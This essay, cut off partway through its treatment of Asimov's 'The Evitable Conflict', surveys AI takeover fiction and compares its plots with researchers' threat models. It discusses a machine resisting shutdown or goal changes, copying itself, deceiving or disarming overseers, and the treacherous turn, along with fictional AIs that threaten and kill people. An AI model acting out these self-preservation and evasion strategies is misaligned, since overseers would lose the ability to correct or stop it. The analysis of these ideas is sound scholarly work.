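# Fiction about AI takeover, and stories in which the machine has already won

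## How fiction has pictured machines taking power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event or slow process in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive control over human affairs without the consent of the people they displace. Writers imagined it long before anyone built an electronic computer, and films have since brought the idea to a very large audience. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of a handful of AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Researchers disagree about whether a takeover could happen. Some consider it a serious danger, while others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that an AI would have no desire to take control.

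A *misaligned AI* is an AI system whose aims differ from the ones its makers intended. It need not be hostile to anyone. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. A *language model* is a program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Language models are among the systems that people now worry about, and the text they learn from includes stories about AI takeover.

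Early writers settled on three pictures of how machines might come to rule. People may become unable to do without them, machines built as servants may revolt, or machines may take control for humanity's own good and refuse to give it up. Some stories fit more than one of these pictures.

### Dependence

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, describes him as a sheep farmer on a remote ranch at the time. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied the theory to engines and clocks. He wrote that machines improve from one generation to the next, and that usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for plants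 and animals. In his account, people gladly make each improvement themselves and unintentionally build their own successors.

In Butler's account, people lose power without anyone seizing it. More of them spend their lives tending machines each day, until humans are to machines what horses and dogs are now to humans. Butler expected this to be comfortable, because machines would be free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, and would treat people kindly while they needed them. People would feed machines, mend them and build new ones, at least until machines could reproduce without help (he noticed that machines were already making machines). Much of this is a joke, including a footnote that solemnly identifies a vestigial organ on the underside of a tobacco pipe, but the letter's closing argument has outlived the joke. Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, then adds that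 if people find this impossible, "the mischief is already done" and their servitude has begun.

Butler's argument implies that people have lost power once they can no longer take it back. As he states it, this test is too broad. The settlers of 1863 could not have given up farming either, but few of them would have said that wheat was their master. Something more has to happen before depending on a thing becomes being ruled by it, and Butler does not say what. His letter does suggest, though, that a contest with machines might be over before anyone has declared it.

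Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. In a preface written about thirty years later, he recalled that the newspaper letter was the first part of the book he had composed. The novel includes a treatise by one of the country's scholars, *The Book of the Machines*, which opens with an observer looking at the newly formed earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. Knowing no science, the observer would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. The scholar argues that present machines are an equally poor guide to what machines may become. He asks whether it would not be safer to "nip the mischief in the bud", and his countrymen agree and ban machinery while there is still time, as the letter had recommended.

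E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is set in a future where each person lives alone underground in a six-sided room "like the cell of a bee" and gets whatever they want by pressing a switch. People talk to one another only through the Machine. They have forgotten that human beings built it, they treat it as holy, and they threaten doubters with "Homelessness", which means being put out on the surface to die. Vashti, a contented woman, will not listen when her son Kuno warns her that the Machine is failing. It fails gradually, and people get used to each new fault. They realize the danger too late, when the Machine stops altogether, and only the few people who live on the surface are left to start again.

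Forster's Machine has no evident wishes, and it is doubtful that his story describes a takeover in the sense of an AI gaining control. People can no longer live without the Machine or repair it, and the catastrophe comes when the Machine stops running their lives. Still, the story supplies part of what Butler left out. Butler's farmers could not have given up the plough, but they knew how to make another, while Forster's people have lost both that kind of knowledge and the wish to have it.

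According to Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, Forster's story was a response to H. G. Wells, whose *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899) had put Londoners in a many-tiered underground city connected by railways. Glenn calls Wells's city a technocratic utopia, although most of its inhabitants are oppressed workers. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, finds a broader anxiety in Forster, that people were starting to experience the world through screens and losing the ability to imagine any other way of living.

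### Revolt

Unlike Butler's machines, which bear no ill will, the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) have a grievance. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour of the kind serfs owed. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes workers out of artificial living matter and whose manager promises an end to toil. The robots take over the world's work. Governments then arm them and use them as soldiers, while people, with nothing left to do, stop having children. Eventually the robots organise and kill almost everyone. But the secret of how to make robots is lost, and they face extinction too until two of them discover love and, with it, the power to reproduce.

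Writers before Čapek had already imagined creations that threaten humanity. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to make a mate for his creature because he fears that their descendants would threaten the human species. In *The Wreck of the World* (1889), a novel by Reginald Colebrooke Reade writing as "William Grove", sentient machines rise against humanity in 1948. Čapek added the factory and the labour market. His humans lose power in stages, and the early stages belong to the dependence story. The humans hand over the work first and the weapons afterwards, and the shooting starts only when the robots hold both.

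The play *R.U.R.* was a protest against the rapid growth of technology. Kanta Dihal, a scholar of literature and science, instead reads it against the much older history of slave revolts. Her chapter *Enslaved Minds* does the same with the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014–2016). She observes that throughout history, the people who lived at ease did so by passing their labour to an exploited underclass. A mindless machine could take over that labour without raising a moral problem, but if human slaves were right to rebel, perhaps a machine with a mind would be too.

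Dihal's reading explains why Čapek gives the future to the robots and asks the audience to be moved by it. Reading the play as a simple warning about technology would not explain this. Dihal's reading also shows how much the revolt story depends on a human motive. Without resentment the plot has no cause, whereas Butler's plot doesn't need it. The revolt story has lasted nonetheless, and its most familiar later examples are the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network turns on humanity.

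### Guardianship

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take over without rebelling or malfunctioning. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer to serve everyone for free, under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, who sells cruder household robots, is the first to suffer, because the humanoids ruin his business. People sign over their property in exchange for the service. The humanoids then begin removing dangers, and they treat almost everything as dangerous. They forbid driving, take away sharp tools and end hobbies, since a person might be hurt or disappointed. If anyone remains unhappy, the humanoids use drugs or brain surgery to remove the unhappiness.

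The inventor of the humanoids, an old man called Sledge, is lodging in Underhill's house. He had discovered a new branch of physics, which other people turned into a weapon, and the war that followed devastated his planet. He built the humanoids to keep people from doing that again, and he made the controlling machinery proof against human interference so that nobody could misuse it. When he sees what he has done, he tries to destroy the machinery from a distance, but the safeguards work as he intended and he fails. The humanoids then operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful.

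Williamson published this two years after Hiroshima, and the connection is clear in Sledge's history. Sledge is a scientist who gave people a terrible weapon and then decided that people were the problem. The public became nervous about computers a little later. Atkinson's *The Robots Are Coming* quotes a 1953 article about a "horde of mechanical men" invading civilisation, and a 1955 warning in *Time* that the new machines gave one man the computing ability of 25,000 trained mathematicians. Both appeared too late to influence Williamson, but they suggest how ready his readers were for such a story.

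"With Folded Hands" is also a clear early example of a misaligned AI. The humanoids obediently pursue the aim that Sledge wrote down and have no hidden purpose, but that aim differs from the one he had in mind because he set no limit on what counts as harm. People lose power through a series of favours that they accept or could hardly object to, and by the time they want to refuse, they can't. Other writers were less sure that this would be a bad bargain. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy quietly steer humanity, and the story leaves open whether anyone should mind. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer imposes peace by threat.

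### Hopes that turn into fears

These works are a tiny selection from a large literature. The most cited attempt to map the whole is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave. It surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorts the hopes and fears it finds into four pairs. In each pair, people hope for what AI could do for them while they control it, and fear what the same power could become when they do not.

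Cave and Dihal then joined Kate Coughlan of the BBC to find out how well the British public knew these ideas. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Respondents who had heard of AI read one sentence for each hope and each fear. The table gives the shares who recognised each idea from the media or conversation, and the shares who felt concerned about it.

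| Hope | Paired fear | Recognised (hope / fear) | Concerned (hope / fear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | 19% / 13% | 21% / 38% |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | 53% / 55% | 13% / 51% |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | 16% / 20% | 30% / 51% |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | 30% / 44% | 34% / 45% |

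Čapek's revolt is clearly an uprising, and his company's promise of a world without toil is the hope of ease. Forster's underground rooms combine obsolescence with alienation. In Williamson's story, the humanoids provide complete ease and gratification and never withdraw them, so the hope and the fear come true in the same event, and the only change is who decides. The story illustrates Cave and Dihal's point about control better than it fits any single row of their scheme.

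The survey figures cannot separate fear of revolt from fear of unwanted guardians. The sentence that stood for uprising, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", does not mention an uprising, and a respondent could have been thinking of humanoids that serve people. The sentence for obsolescence combined lost jobs with over-reliance on machines and the replacement of human company, and Cave and colleagues acknowledge that they accidentally blurred it with alienation. The figures do suggest that, some years before chatbots became common, Britons knew the dependence story at least as well as the one about computers gaining power, and disliked it slightly more. Fourteen respondents mentioned fiction unprompted when they explained what AI was, and every specific work they named was a film or a television series.

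### Outside the English-speaking world

Cave and Dihal's scheme describes the stories of the English-speaking West, as the later survey paper says. *R.U.R.*, which is Czech, is an exception in a largely British and American canon. Kelley and colleagues noted in 2021 that much of the research on public attitudes also came from Western, English-speaking countries. Partly to correct this, they surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Korea. For the stories themselves, the main corrective is *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal. Its premise is that Hollywood dominates ideas of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, while other cultures have imagined intelligent machines in their own ways. Each of its 25 chapters covers a region or culture. The book grew out of a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022, according to the Leverhulme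 Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute that Cave directs.

Japan is the usual contrast. Astro Boy, the hero of Tezuka Osamu's comics, is a good robot child with superhuman powers who protects people and makes his own moral judgments. He first appeared in 1951, four years after the American writer Williamson introduced his humanoids, robots that nobody could switch off. Both were created in the aftermath of the atomic bombs. In *Before Astroboy*, the historian Kenji Ito ties Astro Boy to postwar Japan's extreme optimism about science, and specifically about atomic energy, since the character's Japanese name means "mighty atom". Ito (2010) traces him to the occupation years of 1945 to 1952, when expectations of science and technology ran high.

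One beloved character is thin support for a theory about a whole nation, though people have proposed such theories. *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, an MIT Media Lab opinion essay, attributes the difference to religion and to different histories of slavery on an industrial scale. Historical evidence complicates a similar explanation of Chinese attitudes. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western colleagues. An essay at Big Think objects that early followers of those schools often condemned machines. *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to a book on China and machine intelligence, reports that in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), descriptions of self-driving carriages and mechanical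 spy birds already provoked worries about destruction beyond human control.

The pictures also cross borders more easily than the theories imply. In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots on a distant planet decide to make the inhabitants happy and remove every trait that they believe stands in the way, including the drive to reproduce. The population dies out. The plot is almost exactly Williamson's, though the film comes from the other side of the Cold War. A handful of cases cannot show how common each picture is outside English, but they do show that guardianship was not uniquely American and that a friendly robot could be a national hero.

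### AI researchers as authors

For most of this history, novelists wrote the stories and scientists occasionally quoted them. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way described in *Erewhon*. In the 2010s and 2020s, people who study or build AI started to write the stories themselves. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a tale about a company whose secret AI helps it take over the world. *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, narrates the coming years in dated instalments. A work like *AI 2027* is usually called a *scenario*, meaning a dated, step-by-step story of a possible future, written to inform a judgment about that future. Butler, writing as Cellarius, left readers to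 guess how much he meant, but readers can check a scenario's dates against what happens.

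## The parts of a takeover plot and what drama does to them

The writer of a takeover story must decide the machine's motive, its route to power, how quickly it gets there, how people can oppose it and how the story ends. The choices that make a good plot often conflict with what researchers who worry about AI expect to happen.

The conflict is easiest to see in three works about a military computer with too much responsibility. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, the American government gives a computer permanent control of its nuclear weapons because it expects a machine without emotions to keep the peace better than politicians do. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two are soon exchanging mathematics that no one can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country,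 and the leaders give in. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps most of this plot.

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) opens long after the machine's victory. The United States, the Soviet Union and China built computers to fight a third world war, and the computers merged into one mind, AM. It killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive underground and tortures. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with machines. By 2029 the survivors are winning, so Skynet sends a robot assassin back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to their leader.

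| Part | *Colossus* | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | *The Terminator* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To prevent war, as its makers asked | Hatred of its makers | To remove a threat to itself |
| Route to power | Governments give it missiles and it threatens to use them | War computers merge and turn their weapons on everyone | It runs the nation's defences and starts a nuclear war |
| Speed | Control soon after its makers switch it on | Extermination, then endless captivity | An instant decision, then decades of war |
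| Opposition | Scientists who try to disarm the missiles in secret | Five prisoners | A resistance army, and in 1984 one woman and one soldier |
| Ending | The machine rules | The machine rules over a single survivor | People destroy one robot, with the war still to come |

### Malice and indifference

AM's motive, hatred, is the easiest to write. It hates its makers because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it except wage war, and its revenge never ends. Hatred gives an author a villain who talks and takes a personal interest in the other characters.

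People who study the risk mostly reject this picture. Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, that nearly all careful accounts attribute the danger to indifference. In the best-known illustration, from the physicist Stephen Hawking, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill in the valley.

Indifference doesn't explain why a machine would want power. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess would have a better chance with more computers and electricity, and it can't win if somebody switches it off. Nearly the same means would help if its goal were to cure cancer. Eden cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive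 in such systems, and adds that the argument makes several assumptions. An obvious one is that the machine never decides it has done enough.

The ant comparison is therefore slightly misleading, because ants can't cancel a dam, whereas people can switch off a computer. A machine with a goal to protect would have reason to watch people closely, and perhaps to deceive or disarm them, even if it disliked no one. Skynet is roughly in this position. When Kyle Reese, the soldier who follows the assassin back to 1984, explains the war, he says the computer decided that people of every nationality were dangerous to it, and he doesn't mention hatred. Eden presents Skynet as malevolent, and the scenes of robots gunning people down support that reading. Cameron gives Reese's explanation a few seconds and most of the film to a killer with a metal skull, so it's understandable that audiences remember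 the killer better.

Colossus is closer still to the takeover that researchers describe. Its makers told it to prevent war, and it does so by threatening to kill anyone who interferes. Jones makes this dramatic without giving the machine a grudge, though he does have it make speeches often.

A viewer who thinks the danger is malice can dismiss it by pointing out that computers don't hate. This is a reasonable answer to Ellison, but it doesn't address the argument that a machine might seize power as a means to some other goal. Eden complains that critics often attack film plots as though researchers had proposed them.

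A hateful machine also draws attention away from the people who built it. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) grades failures by how far people intended them: accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. A negligent failure is one that nobody foresaw but somebody could have. The paper labels dozens of real cases, from fatal accidents with factory robots to biased hiring software, and uses the accidental and negligent labels far more often than the malicious one. The cases were hand-picked, so the proportions mean little, but the categories fit *Colossus*, where people make the worst mistake before the machine has done anything. Charles Forbin, the computer's designer, voices doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, and the President dismisses them.

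### Starting with the bomb

Governments have already put all three machines in charge of a nuclear arsenal or a war, so the author can change who rules the world with a single decision by the machine. A missile launch is also easy to film.

In arguments about real systems, the machine usually starts with very little control and has to acquire power. The suggested methods would be dull to watch. The machine might copy itself onto other computers or persuade the people guarding it to let it out. It might also be so useful that companies and governments connect it to more and more of what they do. Some writers point out that if the machine did set out to kill people, an engineered disease would be much more efficient than humanoid robots with guns.

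Keeping computers away from nuclear weapons is a sensible rule, and someone who knew only the films might think it was enough to stay safe. But it would do nothing about a system that gained influence through office software. The films also teach people to look for a moment of seizure. A company that gives an AI access to its accounts to save money doesn't look like a victim, and a screenwriter would probably cut the scene because it lacks drama.

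Jones handles the machine's need for human labor better than his use of missiles suggests. Even after Colossus has made its threats and won, it depends on people to do things for it, and one of its first orders is for Forbin to build a larger computer on the Isle of Wight. (In the film, the site is Crete, and half a million people are evicted.) Cameron avoids the need for human builders by giving his machine robot armies.

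### Thirty years of war after a microsecond's thought

Skynet takes a microsecond to decide to exterminate humanity, then spends decades failing to do it. The plot needs the war to last that long so that people have time to lose, regroup, find a leader and start to win.

Many researchers expect a real takeover attempt to succeed or fail quickly. A machine clever enough to plan a takeover could wait until it expected to win, and if it misjudged its strength and acted too early, people could still shut it down. In either case, a long war between well-matched sides would be unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an even faster possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI improves its own design, becomes a better designer, and repeats the process. Under some conditions, it could go from modest ability to superintelligence in days or less.

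Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a newsletter essay from 2024, argues that Bostrom's version is too much like a film. It compares the sudden leap to superintelligence to the single, life-changing moments that screenwriters love, such as the spider bite that creates Spider-Man. Companies were already using AI to help build AI, and no leap had followed. The essay counts more than thirty places where Meta used its own models to filter or produce training data for Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024. Yet Meta needed more staff as AI took on more of the work, and its paper on the model credited 736 people, compared with around 170 for the model's predecessor.

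This is a good objection to the idea that one program could redesign itself overnight. It is weaker as a forecast, because a growing workforce shows only that people were still needed for some of the steps. A reader commented on the essay that self-improvement would become the main force once AI takes over the last steps that depend on people. A count of contributors from 2024 doesn't show whether that will happen.

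So the long war is misleading whichever side is right about self-improvement, because it suggests that people will know when the contest has started and will have years to learn how to fight it. Researchers who expect a sudden attempt think people would not have that time. Those who expect a slow loss of influence think it would take years, but doubt that anyone would recognise it as a contest.

### One villain and a few heroes

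In *Colossus*, the computer watches Forbin all day, so he and a colleague, Cleo Markham, pretend to be lovers in the hope that it will leave them alone in the bedroom at night, where they can pass messages. The plan is to disable the warheads during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates one of the warheads that the engineers have tampered with, and destroys Los Angeles as a punishment. It is a good plot because it needs only a few characters and the enemy is one mind with one set of cameras.

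*Understanding AI* criticizes this habit of reducing large events to a few people. *The Imitation Game* (2014), a film about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, shows about six mathematicians doing work that occupied thousands. The essay finds the same simplification in arguments about AI, particularly in Bostrom's idea of a *singleton*, one superintelligent system that controls the world. Real systems run as many separate copies, because a single copy could not use all the available computing power efficiently and because companies earn money by having the copies serve different customers. Several companies also sell competing systems. If one copy tried to seize power, the essay suggests, people could ask the others for help.

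The last step is doubtful. Copies of a model have the same training and so, presumably, much the same aims. If those aims are misaligned, an assistant that someone asks for help may have the same aims as the attacker. Systems from competing companies offer better protection, provided that they don't all have the same fault. The essay also relied on chatbots starting afresh with each conversation and pursuing no long-term goals. That was a fair description of most products in 2024, but companies now sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. Some pessimists also describe takeovers that don't require a singleton. Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, whom the essay mentions, imagine people losing control to billions of AI systems that gradually become richer and more powerful than humans.

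Even so, the essay is right that the single villain gives a false idea of how people could defend against a takeover. Sarah Connor can crush her enemy in a hydraulic press because it has a body and has come to find her. A system that thousands of organisations use has no control room for a hero to reach. If anyone can stop it, they will probably be engineers, regulators and company boards, who will have to act together, and that is much harder to dramatise than a chase.

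### Endings

Suspense requires that either side could win, so a writer who wants suspense must weaken the machine. Bostrom called the general problem *good-story bias*: people's sense of which futures are likely comes partly from films, and nobody makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without a struggle.

Two of these three works do let the machine win, so the rule isn't absolute. In Ellison's story, humans win a small victory near the end, when four of the prisoners escape torture by dying before AM can intervene. AM then turns the last survivor, Ted, into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself. But even here the author needs human characters, and a machine with no use for people would have no reason to keep five of them. Ellison's solution is that AM keeps them because it hates them. *The Matrix* (1999) solves the same problem by having machines farm people for electricity,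 though Eden remarks that a human body generates only about as much as a potato and needs far more upkeep.

The film and novel versions of *Colossus* end differently. In both, the computer tells Forbin that in time he will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" The film stops there, but the novel adds a second "Never?" that leaves him less sure. Few people saw the film, which cost two million dollars and earned only a few hundred thousand. Dave Kehr, a critic who liked it, still complained that it lacked an effective ending. *The Terminator* was a hit and led to a long series. One flop and one success can't show that audiences reject stories in which humans lose, especially as the flop had no stars, but when people talk about AI now, they bring up *The Terminator*, in which humans can win the war.

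The ending of Cameron's *The Terminator* looks so grim that its comfort is easy to miss. Sarah Connor drives towards a storm knowing that nuclear war is coming, but she also knows that her son will defeat the machines afterwards. When researchers speak of extinction or permanent loss of control, they mean an outcome that humanity can't recover from or learn from.

### Plans that no author can write

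As a young writer, the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author who could work out the plans of a much cleverer mind would already be that clever. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described this problem as a wall that science fiction writers kept hitting when they tried to imagine the future seriously.

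An author can convincingly portray a mind that is faster or better informed than any human. The author can spend a month on a plan that the character forms in a second, and can look up what the character simply knows. The author also controls the world of the story and can make sure that the plan works, as detective novelists have always done. It is harder to portray a mind with ideas that no human would have had.

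Most writers deal with this by keeping the machine's thinking out of sight. In the film of *Colossus*, the two computers begin with the multiplication table, which amuses the scientists, but are soon using a language that no one can interpret. The audience learns how clever the computers are when the scientists stop smiling. Other writers summarise, as Cameron does when Reese covers the start of the war in a few lines. Ellison shows that AM can make people immortal and reshape their bodies, but never explains how. Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, a prize-winning entry in a 2024 contest, makes the lack of explanation its subject. A president announces a plan to great enthusiasm, and officials build huge data centres for it but aren't allowed to ask what they are for.

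These solutions work well for a storyteller, but they are less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a takeover could happen, because the missing step is usually the one a sceptic would want to examine. Filling in that step creates a different problem, since the machine's plan can be no better than one the author can think of. Skynet, for example, has apparently mastered time travel, but its best plan is to send back one gunman, who uses the Los Angeles telephone book to find his target.

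Researchers face Vinge's difficulty too. When asked how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, they can either offer a specific plan, which the listener may find silly, or say that they don't know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, defends the second answer with a comparison to chess. A person playing Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, can predict that it will win but can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does.

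### *Writing Doom*

Suzy Shepherd borrowed that comparison, with credit, for *Writing Doom* (2024), a short film about this problem. It takes place in the writers' room of a political drama whose executives want a superintelligence as the next season's villain. The writers can't make it work. They first think the villain would be too easy to defeat, but a new colleague who is studying for a doctorate in machine learning tells them it would be impossible to defeat.

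The writers then play a game in which one side speaks for humanity and the other for the machine. The humans ask the machine to let them change its goals, and it refuses because that would not help it achieve them. They try to change its code by force, but it has already copied itself elsewhere. They propose turning off the electricity everywhere, but nobody can think of a way to persuade the whole world to do that at once against an enemy it can't see. The writers give up and call the producers, who tell them to drop the "super" and write an ordinary AI story.

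The film came out of *Superintelligence Imagined*, a 2024 contest run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute asked entrants what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. Its brief assumed there was a threat and stated that people should expect to lose control of machines more capable than themselves. The institute received more than 180 entries and added a grand prize of $20,000 for Shepherd's.

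Shepherd described how she wrote the film in the Future of Life Institute interview *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024). One AI safety researcher approved an early draft after some corrections. About a week before filming, another reader told her that the script didn't worry him because it left out the main point, the *treacherous turn*, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its own aims once nobody can stop it. She added a speech about a five-year-old who inherits a billion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Every candidate knows more than the child, and the dishonest ones will behave well until they are in charge. She said the same reader also objected to a line she had copied from the contest's web page.

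The film handles most of the five parts better than the earlier works. Its imagined machine is indifferent, starts without weapons and would win quickly. Shepherd gets round Vinge's difficulty by never showing the machine. One of her characters complains that the other side keeps winning simply by claiming to be smarter, and the complaint deserves a better answer than it gets. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so the better calculator nearly always wins. Intelligence may count for less in politics and war, which involve luck, secrets and physical delays. Understanding AI also uses the chess program, but to support the opposite conclusion. It makes a point that nobody in Shepherd's writers' room suggests, which is that the game becomes much fairer if the human player has a strong program too.

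The film has its own dramatic bias. Shepherd says she became afraid of AI from hearing an intelligent person become frightened, not from big action scenes, and she tried to reproduce that experience for the audience. Her machine-learning student is gloomy and sincere, and admits that the arguments are fuzzy, a line she included on advice. No character with equal knowledge argues against him. When her interviewer raised the idea of an expert sceptic, Shepherd thought she would have been tempted to give that character arguments she found weak. Her worried expert is a fairer way to make people afraid than Cameron's killer robot, but it still gives viewers the feeling before they have checked the reasons for it.

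Her characters find an ending by setting the season in the present and making it about people trying to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until they understand how to control it. Human choices still matter at that stage and either side could win, which restores the suspense without the writers having to make the machine stupid.

### Is the distortion a fair price?

Shepherd accepts some inaccuracy to make herself understood. Her technical readers suggested corrections that made the dialogue sound like a philosophy paper, so she kept some of the looser lines, including a remark that ChatGPT wants to be helpful. She also defends cruder films than her own. She told the Future of Life Institute that even an exaggerated story gives people the idea, and that many viewers may have first encountered the concept of artificial intelligence in *The Terminator*. Even an inaccurate picture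 may help someone who has never thought about the subject.

Eden thinks the robot uprising became so familiar that people mistook it for the scientific claim, and that this confusion did serious harm by repeatedly derailing the debate. He doesn't measure the effect and relies on his judgement from years of work on the subject, but his examples include published attacks on researchers for plots they had tried to disown.

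Some dramatic distortions do more harm than others. A viewer who believes that a chatbot "wants" things in the ordinary sense will still have roughly the right expectations about what the program will do, so that belief does little harm. Expecting the machine to show hatred first, or to start a war that people will have years to win, is more harmful because it affects what the viewer would treat as a warning and how long they would wait before acting on one.

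Shepherd is also uneasy about how well fiction persuades. She believes the argument of her film, but she knows she could have made an equally good film about why AI risk doesn't matter.

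## How the discovery that the machine has already won works

The writers in Shepherd's film saved their plot by setting it before anyone had built a superintelligence. Other authors begin after the machine has taken control and let the characters, and usually the reader, believe that people are still in charge. The *already-won twist* is the late disclosure that the machine had control before anyone knew there was a contest. It gets around the rule that suspense needs a beatable machine, because the reader isn't wondering who will win. The author can therefore make the machine as strong as they like.

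Such stories usually take four steps. The author first makes it seem that people are in charge or can at least still win. Small things then go wrong, each with an innocent explanation. The story then reveals that the machine has already won, often through an expert or the machine itself. Finally, the characters or the reader look back and see that the machine caused what had looked like accidents or incompetence. If the author includes too few small anomalies, the revelation is still a shock, but it leaves little to reinterpret.

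Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" takes all four steps, and almost all of it is conversation.

### Twenty thousand tons of steel

The story, from Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is set in 2052. The Earth has four Regions, each with a Machine, an enormous computer that plans the Region's economy. The Machines count as robots, so they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm. War, famine and unemployment are over. People follow the Machines' advice voluntarily because it is good.

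Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried all the same. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much. A canal in Mexico is two months late, output has fallen at the mercury mines of Almaden in Spain, and a plant that grows food at Tientsin in China is laying off workers. These problems are minor, and the world would use up the extra steel in a few days. But the Machines aren't supposed to make mistakes, and Byerley fears that small imbalances could be the first step towards a final war. He asks Susan Calvin, an elderly specialist in robot psychology, for help.

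Byerley had already asked Vincent Silver, research director at the company Calvin works for, to have his staff inspect the Machines. Silver told him that no human could, because mathematicians had spent years designing an artificial brain, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on, and the Machines came out of the tenth such step. Byerley then gave a Machine the data on the steel, its earlier answer and what had actually happened, and asked it to explain the difference. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver said the Machine might lack data, though he thought this unlikely, or the First Law might prevent it from answering a question that implied it could harm someone.

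So before the investigation begins, people can't inspect the Machines and the Machines won't explain themselves. This is already most of a takeover, but it doesn't read like one because Byerley and Calvin talk about faults, as if the Machines were still equipment that people own. Deseret News (2026) described the plot the same way, telling readers that the Machines "are starting to glitch".

### Four interviews

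Byerley has toured the Regions and interviewed the official in charge of each. He goes through his records with Calvin.

Ching Hso-lin, in Shanghai, looks after more than half of the world's people and cheerfully calls his job a sinecure, since the Machine does the work. He says the layoffs at Tientsin are temporary. His Region lives largely on yeast, and nobody can perfectly forecast the public's changing taste in it. He adds that waste is still under a tenth of one per cent, but Byerley points out that it used to be nearer a thousandth. Ching replies that the industry has grown twentyfold since then and that complexity brings errors. That sounds reasonable, but waste may have risen a hundredfold. He also mentions, as a curiosity, a man called Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant failed when a rival with better equipment opened in the same city. The Machine had allowed the rival to open but,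 oddly, had not warned Vrasayana to modernise.

In the Tropic Region's new capital in Nigeria, Lincoln Ngoma is too pleased with his Region's growth to care about a late canal. He thinks of the Machine as a labour-saving device and says his people could do without it if they had to. He eventually remembers a cave-in. The engineer, Francisco Villafranca, had not allowed for heavy rain on the cutting. Villafranca claimed that he had followed the Machine's answer exactly and that the answer had been different the first time. Nobody believed him, and he resigned. Ngoma adds that Villafranca belonged to the Society for Humanity, whose members he considers harmless cranks who think the Machines are destroying human initiative.

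Madame Szegeczowska governs Europe from Geneva. The region has become an economic appendage of the North and is comfortable that way. She compares it to Greece under Rome, "a sort of death, but it was restful". She guesses at once that Byerley suspects the Machines, but she suspects the mine owners. A Northern company owns the Almaden mines, and she doubts that its directors consult the Machine at all. But the company is selling the mines to a group of Spaniards, who can be trusted to follow the Machine's advice.

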